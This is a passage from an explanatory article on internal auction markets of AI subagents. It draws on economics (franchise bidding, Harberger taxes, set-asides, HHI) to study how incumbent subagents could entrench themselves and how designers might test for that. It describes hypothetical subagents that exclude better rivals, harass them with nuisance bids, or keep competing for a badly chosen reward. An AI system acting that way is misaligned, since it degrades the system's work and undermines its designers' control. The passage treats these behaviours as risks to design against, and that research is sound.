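Starting wealth affects whether good newcomers survive bad luck. Suppose a good newcomer gains 1 credit on 60% of its wins and loses 1 on the rest, while a bad one gains on only 40%.

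| Starting credits | Chance that the good newcomer goes bankrupt | Average wins before the bad one goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 |
| 10 | 2% | 50 |

More starting wealth protects good newcomers but also makes each bad one more expensive to test.

### Average runs and best runs

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the market started with three kinds of subagents, which planned, carried out or checked a step. Each could write only short outputs, and together they solved 15.9% of the problems before training. After training, the best run reached 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single complete agent that used the same model without these restrictions. The average run reached 43.9%, so the market usually did worse than the complete agent.

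The averages were better on other tasks. In the table, the complete agents for scientific research and data transfer also improved themselves over time.

| Task | Market, average | Market, best run | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average, 5.0% best |
| Data transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930 |

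The financial test had only 20 questions, so the average lead of 7.5 percentage points is one and a half questions. The result for data transfer is stronger, because even the average of three attempts was well below the competing method's cost. A designer who can train several markets and keep the best one may do better than these averages, but should choose it using questions outside the final test.

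The designers also removed parts of the system one at a time on the financial task.

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich subagents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No rewriting of failed subagents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the average score by 4.5 percentage points, less than the value of one question. Removing either way of creating newcomers lowered it by at least 19 points. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the entry rules rather than the bidding. Without copying, the best run was nearly as good as before, so copying seems mainly to have made success more reliable.

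On MATH, a tenfold increase in rent lowered the average from 43.9% to 41.8%, but lowered the best run from 57.0% to 47.0%. The order of the training problems mattered about as much. A market trained on the hardest problems first finished at about 47%, compared with about 57% for one trained on the easiest first. Subagents that succeed early become the parents of later ones, so an unsuitable starting task could have a lasting effect.

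### Why a generalist's failure to take over proves little

*Economy of Minds* tested whether a generalist would drive out specialists on the financial task by adding a subagent with access to all four research tools, while each specialist had only one. The generalist briefly multiplied around the 11th and 12th training tasks, then shrank back to a single subagent. The specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight subagents each.

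The designers attribute this to the specialists' instructions becoming more precise. The filings specialist learned to match the exact company, document and fiscal year, while the generalist accumulated broad advice about checking everything. The explanation is plausible, and it suggests that wide access to tools doesn't automatically lead to control of a market.

But the test covered one kind of task, and the generalist used the same language model as its rivals, so it had more tools but no greater underlying ability. The number of copies is also an imperfect measure of control, because a single subagent can win many auctions.

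A more serious limitation is that bids were fixed. The generalist couldn't raise its bid when a specialist arrived, build a reputation for fighting newcomers, or take a loss to drive a rival out. The entry rule also guaranteed every eligible newcomer a win at its first auction. The generalist therefore failed to take over when it had no way to exclude rivals, which is much weaker evidence against entrenchment than if it had tried to keep them out and failed.

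Gemp and colleagues make the related criticism that these agents "are not economic actors" because they don't adjust their participation to increase their own profit. The bidders in their own system learn to pursue profit, but only one transaction at a time, so neither system tests a subagent that plans to exclude its rivals.

*Economy of Minds* also freezes its population of subagents when training ends, and stops all payments, rent and new entries. The subagents that hold control at that point keep it as long as the system is in use, even if the tasks change.

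### Copying success can leave one family

In the scientific research run, descendants of a single subagent were responsible for nine of the eleven successful episodes. That family's instructions had improved considerably, from general advice about careful derivations to specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The family may therefore have deserved its dominance, but copying the richest subagents can also produce a dominant family that does the job badly.

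*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with populations of 20 language model agents that solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 credits and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, an altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents replaced it. The agents did not trade with one another, know the rules or remember earlier rounds, so none could plan to exclude the others.

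One version of the market fined agents 500 credits for a wrong answer. Another had no fine but charged agents 1 credit for each token (roughly a word or part of a word) of output. For comparison, a third version had no payments and replaced two random agents per round with altered copies of other random agents.

| | Fines for errors | Charge for output | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
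| Accuracy in the last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Original families left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest family | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The charge for output favored agents that wrote less, and agents that showed less of their work made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, all the surviving agents came from one founder. The randomly replaced population also lost about two agents per round but kept descendants of far more founders, so turnover alone doesn't explain this. Choosing parents from the top five instead of always copying the richest was not enough to preserve variety.

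An internal market that rewards correct final answers would punish mistakes that these agents could make without penalty. But the same problem could arise at an intermediate step if buyers can't tell good work from bad. A designer can reduce the risk by reserving some places for subagents that don't descend from the current leaders, including some with newly written instructions or a different base model. This also makes the theorem's assumption about good newcomers more plausible.

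### Rent and deletion before a fair trial

As in the earlier rent example, a periodic charge can keep out a promising entrant that is waiting to bid. A guaranteed first win solves only part of this problem, because the newcomer must survive until it is eligible for an auction. Suppose it starts with 5 credits, pays rent of 0.50 after every task and is eligible on one task in twelve. It may run out of credits after ten tasks, before it has ever acted.

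Established specialists can also be idle because the current task doesn't need them. In the scientific research run, a protein purification task needed only three of the fourteen available subagents. Three tasks later, a question about receptors took ten steps and involved all five roles, including the literature and verification specialists that had been idle. A higher rent might have removed those specialists between the two tasks. A designer could charge subagents rent only for tasks they were eligible to bid on, and exempt newcomers until they have won a set number of auctions.

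If a subagent goes bankrupt during a task in *Economy of Minds*, the system deletes it, restores the survivors' wealth to what it was before the task and runs the task again. A subagent that drove a rival into bankruptcy therefore loses anything it earned from the rival but gets back whatever it spent, and the rival stays deleted. Subagents with frozen bids can't change them to exploit this, but in a market with strategic bids, an incumbent could ruin a rival within one task at no cost to itself.

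The designer could avoid this by restoring the bankrupt subagent as well and giving it another trial later. Storing failed subagents would also let the system retry them when tasks or rivals change.

### Repeated tests instead of one verdict

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a stricter standard for giving up on a newcomer. It describes an agent that faces a series of decisions and can't calculate every consequence. The agent draws on a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also estimates the reward it will receive. The agent has to meet two requirements.

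- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it often enough to justify ignoring it.

Testing a hypothesis means choosing the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over all its tests, of

reward received − reward promised

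The agent can reject a hypothesis forever only if this record falls without limit. Suppose a hypothesis promises 0.9 but earns only 0.6 on each of its first three tests. Its record is then −0.9. If it keeps its promises from then on, the record stays at −0.9, so the agent can't reject it forever. If a market deleted it after the third test, no later test could reveal that it had improved.

The theory also includes a way to build such an agent. The hypotheses compete in a first-price auction. Each bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller, and the winner receives the reward from the option it recommended. Every hypothesis also receives a regular allowance, the opposite of rent, whether it wins or not. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost everything can eventually afford to bid again, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks toward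 zero on average.

If one option always pays at least 0.5 and is easy to identify, the agent's average reward will be at least 0.5 in the long run. The same holds if the option's payoffs are unpredictable but average 0.5. These guarantees don't require the agent to know in advance which hypotheses are good.

They also don't limit how long it takes to find out. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest one allowance schedule in which the i-th hypothesis on a list receives 1/(n × i²) credits in round n. Among hypotheses that never win in the meantime, the second needs 31 rounds to save 1 credit, which is enough for the highest possible promise. The third needs about 4,550 rounds, and the tenth needs about 10⁴³. A designer would have to give the newcomers that matter a much more generous schedule.

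The theory also doesn't rule out a long blockade. Suppose an incumbent worth 0.9 faces weak competition and wins with promises of 0.6. After 1,000 rounds, it has saved 300 credits. It could then spend 3,000 rounds promising 1 and losing 0.1 each time, which would keep out a rival worth 0.95. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only what happens in the limit.

The theory is myopic by design and has no resale price. Each hypothesis receives the reward from its own recommendation instead of selling a state to the next hypothesis, so the guarantees don't automatically carry over to a bucket brigade. The narrower practical lesson is that a market should be able to retest a newcomer after early failures.

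### What it costs to favor weaker bidders

Governments have long tried to help small firms compete with larger ones, either by reserving some auctions for them or by giving them an advantage in open auctions. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) estimates the cost of both methods from 1,330 US Forest Service timber sales in California between 1982 and 1989. The agency reserved 163 of these sales for small businesses, usually defined as firms with no more than 500 employees.

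The researchers used only the unrestricted sales to build a model of how firms decide to enter and bid. Its predictions for the reserved sales were within 5% of the actual bidder numbers and prices. They then used it to estimate what would have happened if those 163 sales had been open to everyone.

| Estimated average per sale | Open to all | Small firms only |
|---|---|---|
| Small bidders | 2.57 | 4.71 |
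| Large bidders | 1.71 | 0 |
| Price per thousand board feet | $97.30 | $92.00 |
| Total gain per thousand board feet | $119.20 | $98.40 |

Reserving a sale for small firms lowered the price by about 5% and the total gain to the seller and bidders by about 17%. The price fell so little because more small firms took part once large firms were excluded. Without those additional bidders, revenue would have fallen by 30% and the total gain by 28%.

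A bidding subsidy did better in the model than the system of reserved sales. If small firms paid only their bid divided by 1.06 in every sale, they would win as much timber as under that system. Prices would be 4% higher, the total gain would be 2% higher, and large firms would lose less than 2% of their profit. The subsidy raises prices because a large firm has to bid more to beat a subsidized small firm. It also encourages more small firms to enter.

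The Forest Service never used such a subsidy, so this result depends on the model. The benefit also depends on a sizable gap between strong and weak bidders. Athey and colleagues cite two studies of highway contracts in California, where large firms had little cost advantage. Subsidies for small firms raised the state's costs by 3.8% in one study and by less than 1% in the other.

A hypothetical example in the same paper shows why a strong incumbent can be a problem even if it never threatens anyone. A large bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30, and two small bidders' values range from 0 to 10. Entering costs 0.75. The small bidders stay away because they expect to lose, and the large bidder wins at a price of zero. If a small bidder can win by bidding at least a third of the large bidder's bid, all three enter and the average price rises to 8.33. The total gain falls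 by 4, because the large bidder sometimes loses even when its value is the highest.

In an internal market, that price goes to the previous actor, so a subsidy could restore the incentive to do useful early work, although the system would sometimes use a worse subagent for the next step. An auction reserved for newcomers could weaken that incentive if only one newcomer is eligible, because the newcomer could win with a bid close to zero and the previous actor would receive almost nothing. The entry rule in *Economy of Minds* avoids this by making the newcomer pay more than the highest competing bid.

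A small subsidy helps a newcomer that is already close to the incumbent, but one that has to learn first needs a trial with several guaranteed wins. With a 6% advantage, a bid of 9.50 counts as 10.07 and beats an incumbent's bid of 10. The entrant in the earlier example, which was worth 8 before training and 12 afterward, would still lose because its bid of 8 would count as only 8.48. It would need an advantage of more than 25%, which would also let many poor bidders win.

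The designer also has to decide who pays. If the newcomer wins with a bid of 9.50 and pays that amount, the previous actor receives 0.50 less than the incumbent would have paid. The designer can make up the difference, but only from a fixed budget, because subagents can learn to exploit an unlimited supply of credits.

Athey and colleagues found that the Forest Service could have avoided almost all the losses from reserving sales for small firms by choosing sales in which those firms were nearly as efficient as large ones. A designer could likewise hold most trials where the incumbent's lead looks small or a mistake would do little harm. But if all trials took place there, nobody would challenge the incumbent in the states where it seems strongest, and it may seem strong there only because no capable rival has had a chance.

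Some trials should therefore be random. If a trial lowers a task's reward by 20% on average, running trials in 5% of tasks lowers total reward by about 1%. The designer should make the random choice once per task rather than at every step, because a 5% chance at each of ten steps would put a newcomer into about 40% of tasks.

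## Limiting how long control lasts and what wealth can buy

A guaranteed trial gets a newcomer into an auction, but the newcomer still has to wait for control to come up for sale. A designer can sell control for one action, for a fixed number of steps, or until somebody outbids the incumbent. The designer can also limit what an incumbent can do with its past earnings.

### One action, a fixed term or until outbid

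Suppose a subagent can spend 4 credits on preparation that raises the reward by 1 in each of the next ten steps. The system would gain a net 6. The subagent's own gain depends on how long it keeps control and on whether buyers can see the benefit.

| Tenure | Gain if buyers see the benefit | Gain if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| One action | +6 | −3 |
| Five steps | +6 | +1 |
| Until outbid, if that takes at least ten steps | +6 | +6 |

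If the subagent has control for one action, it collects 1 itself and sells the state for 9 more than before. If buyers don't see the benefit, it collects only the 1. Short tenure therefore discourages investment only when the resale price doesn't reflect the benefit.

The problem is worse in a market without resale prices. Posner and Weyl (2017), in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly*, imagine a government that auctions one-year leases on apartments. A tenant who repaints makes the apartment more attractive to everyone, and so has to bid more to keep it. The extra money goes to the government, so the tenant doesn't repaint. In a bucket brigade, the extra money would go to the subagent that made the improvement.

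Long terms of control make better rivals wait. If a rival worth 2 more per step appears with four steps left in the incumbent's term, the system loses 8. With 49 steps left, it loses 98, and the incumbent gets all the practice while the rival waits. A longer term also lengthens the planning horizon. If control lasts for 50 steps, a subagent that considers only one transaction can still plan 50 steps ahead, and no buyer has to judge the states in between.

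In *Economy of Minds*, control lasts for one action. The framework of Chang and colleagues also covers skills that run for several steps, and in Richard Ngo's model, subagents would buy control for the next N steps. None of the three varies how long control lasts on the same task, so the best evidence on long periods of control comes from outside AI.

### Why cable companies kept their franchises

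Some services are cheapest when a single company provides them. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz proposed that companies compete for the right to be that provider, with the franchise going to the one that offered customers the best terms. In an internal market with long tenure, subagents likewise compete at the auction, and the winner then faces no competition until the next one.

Williamson (1976) challenged this idea in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*. Competition may be strong for the first contract but weak at renewal, because the incumbent has already paid for its equipment. Suppose a franchise is worth 10 to the incumbent and 12 to a rival, but the rival must first spend 3 on equipment. The rival can bid at most 9, so it loses.

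Williamson's main example was cable television in Oakland, California. The winning company had offered a low price, but it fell behind on construction and then negotiated easier terms with the city. Switching to another company would have meant further delay. Williamson thought franchise bidding could work for trucking or postal delivery, where equipment is easier to use elsewhere, but saw little advantage in it for water or electricity.

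Later research found less cause for alarm. *Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) cites Mark Zupan's count that only 7 of 3,516 cable renewal decisions in the 1980s, or 0.2%, removed the incumbent. But a city has no reason to replace a company that serves it well, so the count doesn't show that incumbents behaved badly. *Cable Franchise Renewals* (Zupan, 1989) examined the terms of renewal contracts and argued that bad behavior by incumbents might be the exception.

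In *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets*, Prager (1990) surveyed local officials across the United States. Companies broke some promises after winning a franchise, but the problem was not severe. Concern for their reputation seemed to restrain them, while price regulation seemed to make their behavior worse. The survey may be too favorable to the companies, since some officials were judging ones that their own governments had chosen.

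Incumbents did have some protection from competition. Between 2005 and 2008, nineteen states made it easier for new companies to enter local cable markets. *Barriers to Entry and Competitive Behavior* (Bagchi and Sivadasan, 2017) found that prices for basic service then fell by about 5.5–6.8%, while the average price of the more popular expanded package did not change significantly. *Essays in cable television*, a doctoral dissertation, found that companies took less advantage of price deregulation in several markets with potential entrants. Some cities had created such entrants by dividing their territory among several companies. A designer could divide related states among several incumbents in the same way, so that each has a capable neighbor.

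Long contracts don't always cause trouble. London Underground took competitive bids for a thirty-year contract to run its electricity network, and according to *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, the problems seen in Oakland did not arise.

The cable companies' advantages at renewal carry over to subagents to different degrees.

| Advantage at renewal | Could a subagent have it? |
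|---|---|
| Equipment already paid for | Yes, in the form of private notes or skills learned on the job |
| Poor service that a city could see but not prove in court | Partly, because a designer needs no court but may be unable to judge an intermediate step |
| A 1984 law that made it harder to refuse renewal | Only if the designer's own rules favor incumbents |
| Delay while a replacement builds its network | Only if the replacement has to learn first, or can't read the incumbent's work |

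Neeman and Orosel describe a remedy for the first advantage, in which a winning rival pays the incumbent for its equipment. In the example above, the rival would subtract 3 from its bid, as before, and offer 9. The incumbent would also bid 3 less, or 7, because it receives 3 if it loses, so the better rival wins. A designer could give rivals a free copy of an incumbent's notes, much as the court ordered Google to share data, but subagents would then have less reason to write notes.

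### Keeping control until someone bids more

Neeman and Orosel propose a license that lasts until another company outbids the incumbent. In each period of their model, the incumbent chooses good or bad service, and bad service earns more at first. A rival may then pay a small amount to prepare a bid, and the incumbent may respond with its own. The higher bid wins. A tie goes to the incumbent if its service was good and to the rival if it was bad.

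An incumbent that serves well can therefore match any reasonable bid and stay, while one that serves badly loses control at the next challenge. If profits are steady, good service pays when

profit from good service > (1 − δ) × profit from bad service

where δ is again the weight on the next period's profit. If good service earns 3 and bad service earns 10, δ has to exceed 0.7. A myopic incumbent, with a δ of zero, always chooses bad service. Keeping control is a reward that only a far-sighted subagent values, so this rule disciplines the subagents that a designer who wants myopia is trying to avoid. A myopic subagent does good work only if the current transaction pays for it.

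The model also has a bad equilibrium, in which nobody challenges the first incumbent however poor its service is. Rivals expect the incumbent to match any bid, so they spend nothing on bidding. This equilibrium disappears if rivals have limited memories and judge an incumbent only by what it has done since taking over. A designer could encourage this by hiding incumbents' identities and older records from bidders.

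### Naming a price and having to sell at it

Posner and Weyl would let owners keep an asset for as long as they like, provided they publicly name a price, pay a percentage of it every year, and sell to anyone who offers that price. A higher price protects the owner from a forced sale but increases the annual charge. Posner and Weyl suggest a charge of 5–10% a year for most assets. They call this system a Harberger tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger, who proposed a similar one in the 1960s to raise revenue.

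*Redesigning Spectrum Licenses* (Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang, Cato Institute, 2017) proposed the same rule for radio spectrum, with a charge of 10–20%, partly to stop companies from hoarding spectrum to keep competitors out. The paper calls this a depreciating license because part of the owner's stake returns to the government each year and the owner has to buy it back. In an internal market, a subagent could hold a similar license to act in a certain kind of state.

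Suppose an incumbent values control at 10, a rival values it at 12, and the charge is 10% per period.

| Price named | Charge per period | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 1.00 | The rival buys, and the incumbent breaks even on the sale |
| 11.90 | 1.19 | The rival buys, and the incumbent gains 1.90 |
| 13.00 | 1.30 | The rival can't afford to buy |

An incumbent that names 13 to block the rival pays 0.30 more per period than if it named its true value, and it gives up a profitable sale. But if keeping the rival out protects 1 credit per period of income elsewhere, the extra payment alone would make blocking unprofitable only if the charge exceeded 33%. An incumbent that knew its rival's limit could name 12.10 instead and pay only 0.21 more per period than if it named its true value.

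The charge is better at stopping owners from holding out for a high price. With a 10% charge, adding 1 to the price costs the owner 0.10 per period and brings in 1 more if a better user arrives and still buys. According to Posner and Weyl's book *Radical Markets*, owners name their true value when the charge equals the chance that such a user appears. If that chance is 25%, owners facing a 10% charge still gain on average by asking slightly more than their true value.

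*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) replaces the named price with an occasional second-price auction. An incumbent that wins pays a charge of τ times the second-highest bid, and one that loses receives the remaining share, 1 − τ, of that bid from the winner. The license is a rental with no resale price, like the apartment leases, when τ = 1, and permanent ownership when τ = 0. The τ = 0 case closely resembles a credit-conserving market in which the previous actor can bid for the state it is selling. The seller then has reason to bid more than the state is worth to it, because its bid may set the price the buyer pays.

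Weyl and Zhang show that the incumbent bids more than its own worth by

(1 − τ) × (1 − F) / f

where F is the chance that the rival is worth less than the incumbent's bid, and f is the probability density at that bid. The incumbent also invests less than it should, stopping when one more credit of improvement would cost 1 − τ instead of 1. The table applies these formulas to an incumbent worth 10 and a rival equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20. It assumes that the cost of each further improvement rises steadily.

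| Charge (τ) | Incumbent's bid | Auctions in which it blocks a better rival | Average value lost per auction | Investment, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.00 | 25% | 0.63 | 100% |
| 10% | 14.74 | 24% | 0.56 | 90% |
| 50% | 13.33 | 17% | 0.28 | 50% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A small charge does little harm to investment, because it first discourages improvements that were barely worth making. Here a 10% charge reduces investment by 10% but the net benefit from investment by only 1%. Weyl and Zhang prove that, under their assumptions, the best charge is always above 0% and below 100%. In their numerical example, the best charge is about 34% but raises total value by only about 2%. The best charge approaches zero as the number of rivals becomes very large, so a designer who can supply many capable competitors has less use for a charge.

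### Long projects, forced sales and nuisance bids

Charges reduce the investor's share most when an investment takes a long time to pay off. If the benefit arrives n periods later, the investor keeps (1 − τ)ⁿ⁺¹ of it. With a 10% charge (τ = 0.1) and a wait of ten periods, the investor keeps 31%.

A bucket brigade can involve hundreds of sales in one episode, and taking 10% of each would have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9 per sale. The earlier improvement, which cost 0.05 and added 0.20 to the final reward, would stop being worthwhile once 14 sales separated it from that reward. The designer should therefore apply the charge to a standing license that covers many episodes rather than to each state within an episode.

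Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang suggest a way to hold fewer auctions. With a 10% annual charge and an auction every three years, an incumbent that loses receives 70% of the final price, and one that wins pays 30% of it. They say this version slows turnover without improving the incentive to invest.

Other critics point to drawbacks that the basic model leaves out. *Property is only another name for decentralized creation of knowledge* (Rallo, 2018) argues that the charge penalizes owners for investing in better estimates of what an asset is worth. A subagent that used a lot of computation to discover that a state was worth more would have to choose between paying a higher charge and risking a forced sale.

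The legal scholar Fennell considers the scheme unworkable as it stands because an asset's value often depends on its neighbors, as a home's value depends on whether a factory opens next door. Subagents could have the same problem if one prepares a state to use two steps later and a rival buys the later step. Selling both steps as a bundle would avoid this, but fewer newcomers could afford the bundle.

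A review published by the Cato Institute calls the rule that homeowners must sell to anyone who meets their price "horrific". Subagents don't have homes, but a rival could still use forced sales to harass them. Suppose control is worth 10 to an incumbent and 8 to a rival, and the incumbent sets its price at 10. The rival can pay that price, at a loss of 2, to interrupt the incumbent's work or deny it experience. The incumbent receives a fair price, but the system has a worse subagent in control.

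Harassing an incumbent is cheaper in the auction version. A rival that values control at 5 could bid 9 without meaning to win, which at a 10% charge would raise the incumbent's payment from 0.50 to 0.90. The rival pays nothing unless it wins by mistake. Losing bids don't raise the incumbent's payment when the charge depends on a price the incumbent names itself.

A fee on each bid would discourage nuisance bids. At 1%, the rival would pay 0.09 each time it bid 9. But the fee would also discourage honest newcomers that expect to lose at first, so the designer could waive it for their first few bids. Allowing forced sales only between episodes would prevent rivals from interrupting a task.

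Even without harassment, the theory may not fit an internal market. Weyl and Zhang assume that new buyers arrive for each auction and that an incumbent's worth changes independently from one auction to the next. They warn that their results may not hold when the same few bidders often compete, as subagents usually do.

### What an incumbent can do with its wealth

Wealth can buy higher bids, longer survival and more descendants. It doesn't buy higher bids in *Economy of Minds*, where bids are fixed, or in Chang and colleagues' markets, where they are unlimited.

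Wealth also indicates which subagents have been useful, and a limit can make it a less reliable indicator. On a task that involved tuning a chip to run a neural network efficiently, *Economy of Minds* paid subagents only for results that set a new record, and wealth built up among those that repeatedly contributed to such results. In one run, both descendants of a "historian" subagent, which summarized earlier trials, went bankrupt despite coming from an established family, because they earned less than their rent.

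The supply of credits also affects performance. On the MATH problems, cutting all rewards to a fifth lowered average accuracy from 43.9% to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. These results suggest that making subagents gain or lose credits either faster or slower can hurt performance, although the experiments did not test wealth limits.

**A cap on wealth** limits how long an incumbent can fund a bidding war. In an earlier example, a cap of 20 credits would cut the time the incumbent could block a better rival from 3,000 rounds to 200. A cap also limits free threats in second-price auctions where subagents can't bid more than they own. But the cap must be higher than the value of the most valuable state, or the best subagent can't bid honestly.

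A wealth cap can also make blocking cheaper. Suppose control is worth 10 per round to an incumbent, which normally pays 8 and keeps 2. Once it reaches the cap, it can't keep that 2, so it gives up nothing by bidding 10 to keep a newcomer out. The designer can make blocking costly again by recording profits above the cap in a separate score that decides which subagents survive and have descendants. The score would also preserve information about earnings that the cap hides.

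**Expiring credits** stop an incumbent from relying on credits it earned long ago. If 5% of every subagent's credits expire each round, one that earns 2 a round can never hold more than about 40. After it stops earning, it loses half its credits in about 14 rounds. The entrant described earlier, which lost all 6 of its credits to a flat rent in six rounds, would still have 4.4 if 5% expired each round instead.

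Expiry also hurts specialists needed for rare tasks. One with 10 credits would have 3.6 left after 20 idle rounds. Expiry gives a rich incumbent a reason to spend credits on blocking before they disappear. The designer could exempt each subagent's starting sum from expiry. Sharing the expired credits among families would keep the market from running short, and a family would gain nothing by adding false identities.

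**Diminishing returns to spending** can limit a rich subagent's influence where contributions add up, as in Ngo's proposed votes on the agent's goals. In an ordinary auction, they don't change who wins. If each bid counted as its square root, bids of 144 and 100 would count as 12 and 10, and the higher bid would still win. To change the result, the designer would have to penalize rich bidders specifically. If a rich subagent's bid counted for only 80% of its amount, a bid of 12 would count as 9.6 and lose to a newcomer's bid of 10, leaving the system 2 worse off.

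**A reward set outside the market** prevents subagents from buying influence over the goal, however rich they become. But they also can't correct a badly chosen reward, and will compete to earn it even when doing so no longer serves the designer's purpose. The designer therefore needs a way to change the reward that doesn't depend on subagents' wealth.

Most of these rules remain proposals for internal markets.

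| Rule | Status in internal markets |
|---|---|
| Control for one action | Tested, including in *Economy of Minds* |
| Control for several steps | Tested with ready-made skills, but not compared with shorter tenure |
| Control until outbid | Proposed, supported by theory about franchises |
| Named prices and depreciating licenses | Proposed, supported by theory about property and licenses |
| Wealth caps and expiring credits | Proposed |
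| Diminishing returns to votes | Proposed in Ngo's model |
| Reward set outside the market | Used in the Hayek machine, *Economy of Minds* and Chang and colleagues' markets, but not compared with votes on the goal |

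## Testing a market for an entrenched subagent

Few of these rules have a track record in internal markets, so a designer has to check whether the finished market still lets a better subagent take over. Each subagent's market share is the easiest thing to measure and helps identify which subagents to examine, but finding out whether an incumbent is entrenched requires an experiment.

### What a large share can and can't show

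Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose five subagents win 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the auctions for one kind of state. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. If one subagent won every auction, it would be 10,000. If the subagents with 30% and 15% belong to one family, counting them together adds 2 × 30 × 15 = 900 points.

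*Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission calls a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. A market split equally among firms exceeds that threshold only if there are five or fewer. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. Companies can rebut the presumption with other evidence. The agencies had raised the HHI thresholds in 2010 and returned to the 1982 figures in 2023. They have kept the 2023 guidelines under the second Trump administration, partly for stability, according to The Global Legal Post.

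These presumptions apply to mergers, so a firm that reaches a 40% market share by selling a better product doesn't trigger them. In an internal market, the closest events to a merger are two subagents pooling their profits and the deletion of a rival. A designer could reasonably review either one if it raises the HHI by more than 100.

The level of the index is much harder to interpret. If the best subagent and its clone each win half the auctions, the HHI is 5,000, or 10,000 if they are counted as one family, even though the clone pushes the price up to the state's full worth. The index can also be low when incumbents are entrenched. If ten kinds of state each have a different entrenched incumbent and equal numbers of auctions, the HHI is only 1,000 for the whole market but 10,000 within each kind, so the designer should calculate it for each kind separately.

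Economists argued for decades about whether concentration shows a lack of competition. Joe Bain reported in the 1950s that concentrated industries earned higher profits, and many readers concluded that large firms were keeping prices high. In 1973 Harold Demsetz argued that firms with lower costs or better products grow larger and earn more, so concentration and profit can rise together in a competitive market. To test the two explanations, he looked at small firms, which should also benefit from high prices. In his data, only large firms earned more where concentration was higher.

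A designer could make the same comparison with subagents that win only occasionally. If all the subagents are holding bids down, the occasional winners should also earn unusually large profits. But the comparison can't detect exclusion, because rivals stay poor whether an incumbent is shutting them out or is better than they are. Unlike Demsetz, the designer can add a competitor of known quality and see what happens.

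### Planting a better entrant

The test should run on a copy of the market, with wealth, records and bidding habits intact and with payments, learning and deletion on. The designer first has to confirm that the entrant is better. One way is to give control to the incumbent in some copies of a saved state and to the entrant in others, then compare their average final rewards after costs. If single outcomes typically vary by 2 credits, 64 runs of each leave a typical error of about 0.35 credits in the difference between the averages, which is small enough to tell a subagent worth 12 credits from one worth 10.

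The designer then adds the entrant to the market and counts the rounds until the entrant takes control, which could be defined, for example, as winning 16 of 20 consecutive auctions for that kind of state. The designer should also record every bid, every payment and both subagents' wealth. The count has to be interpreted differently under each rule.

| Rule | If the incumbent isn't entrenched | Warning sign |
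|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed bids | The entrant raises its bid past 10 and then keeps winning | The incumbent bids above 10 and takes losses |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | The entrant bids 12, wins at once and pays about 10 | The entrant stops bidding while the incumbent bids far above 10 |
| Guaranteed first win, fixed bids | The entrant wins its first auction and later ones | The entrant runs out of credits between auctions |
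| Subsidized trial, then open bidding | The entrant stays in control after the trial | The entrant loses control when the subsidy ends |

The test has to last longer than the incumbent's credits. Suppose an incumbent whose work is worth 10 a round matches an entrant's bid of 11 in a first-price auction. It loses 1 credit a round, so with 60 credits it can continue for about 60 rounds. A 50-round test would stop shortly before the incumbent ran out of credits and could no longer block the entrant.

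One run proves little, because the same market can perform differently each time. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) ran a market of six language models twice on the same 50 programming tasks, and it solved 29 the first time and 23 the second. If a planted entrant takes control in 20 out of 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 successes in 60 runs, that limit falls to 5%. The designer should also report the runs in which the entrant never takes control, because averaging only the successful runs would make a badly entrenched market look open.

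If the entrant fails, the designer can repeat the test with one condition changed.

| Change | What the barrier probably was, if the entrant now succeeds |
|---|---|
| Make the entrant keep bidding up to its worth | The entrant was deterred, or had learned to bid badly |
| Give every subagent the same wealth | The incumbent's savings |
| Exempt the entrant from rent and deletion | The rules for removing subagents |
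| Hide past bids and identities | The incumbent's reputation, or its ability to react |
| Pay the entrant the measured value of the state it leaves | Later buyers that undervalue its work |

An entrant as good as the incumbent (worth 10) and a worse one (worth 8) should go through the same test. If the worse one also takes control and keeps it, the market favors newcomers regardless of quality.

Published experiments have covered only parts of this test. Gemp and colleagues reran their translation market with more subagents on each link, using three trials per setting. But the rivals competed from the start, so none had to displace an established winner. The full test, which has only been proposed, would add an entrant already known to be better than a settled incumbent and measure how long it takes to replace the incumbent under different rules.

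### Offering a sacrifice that depends on keeping control

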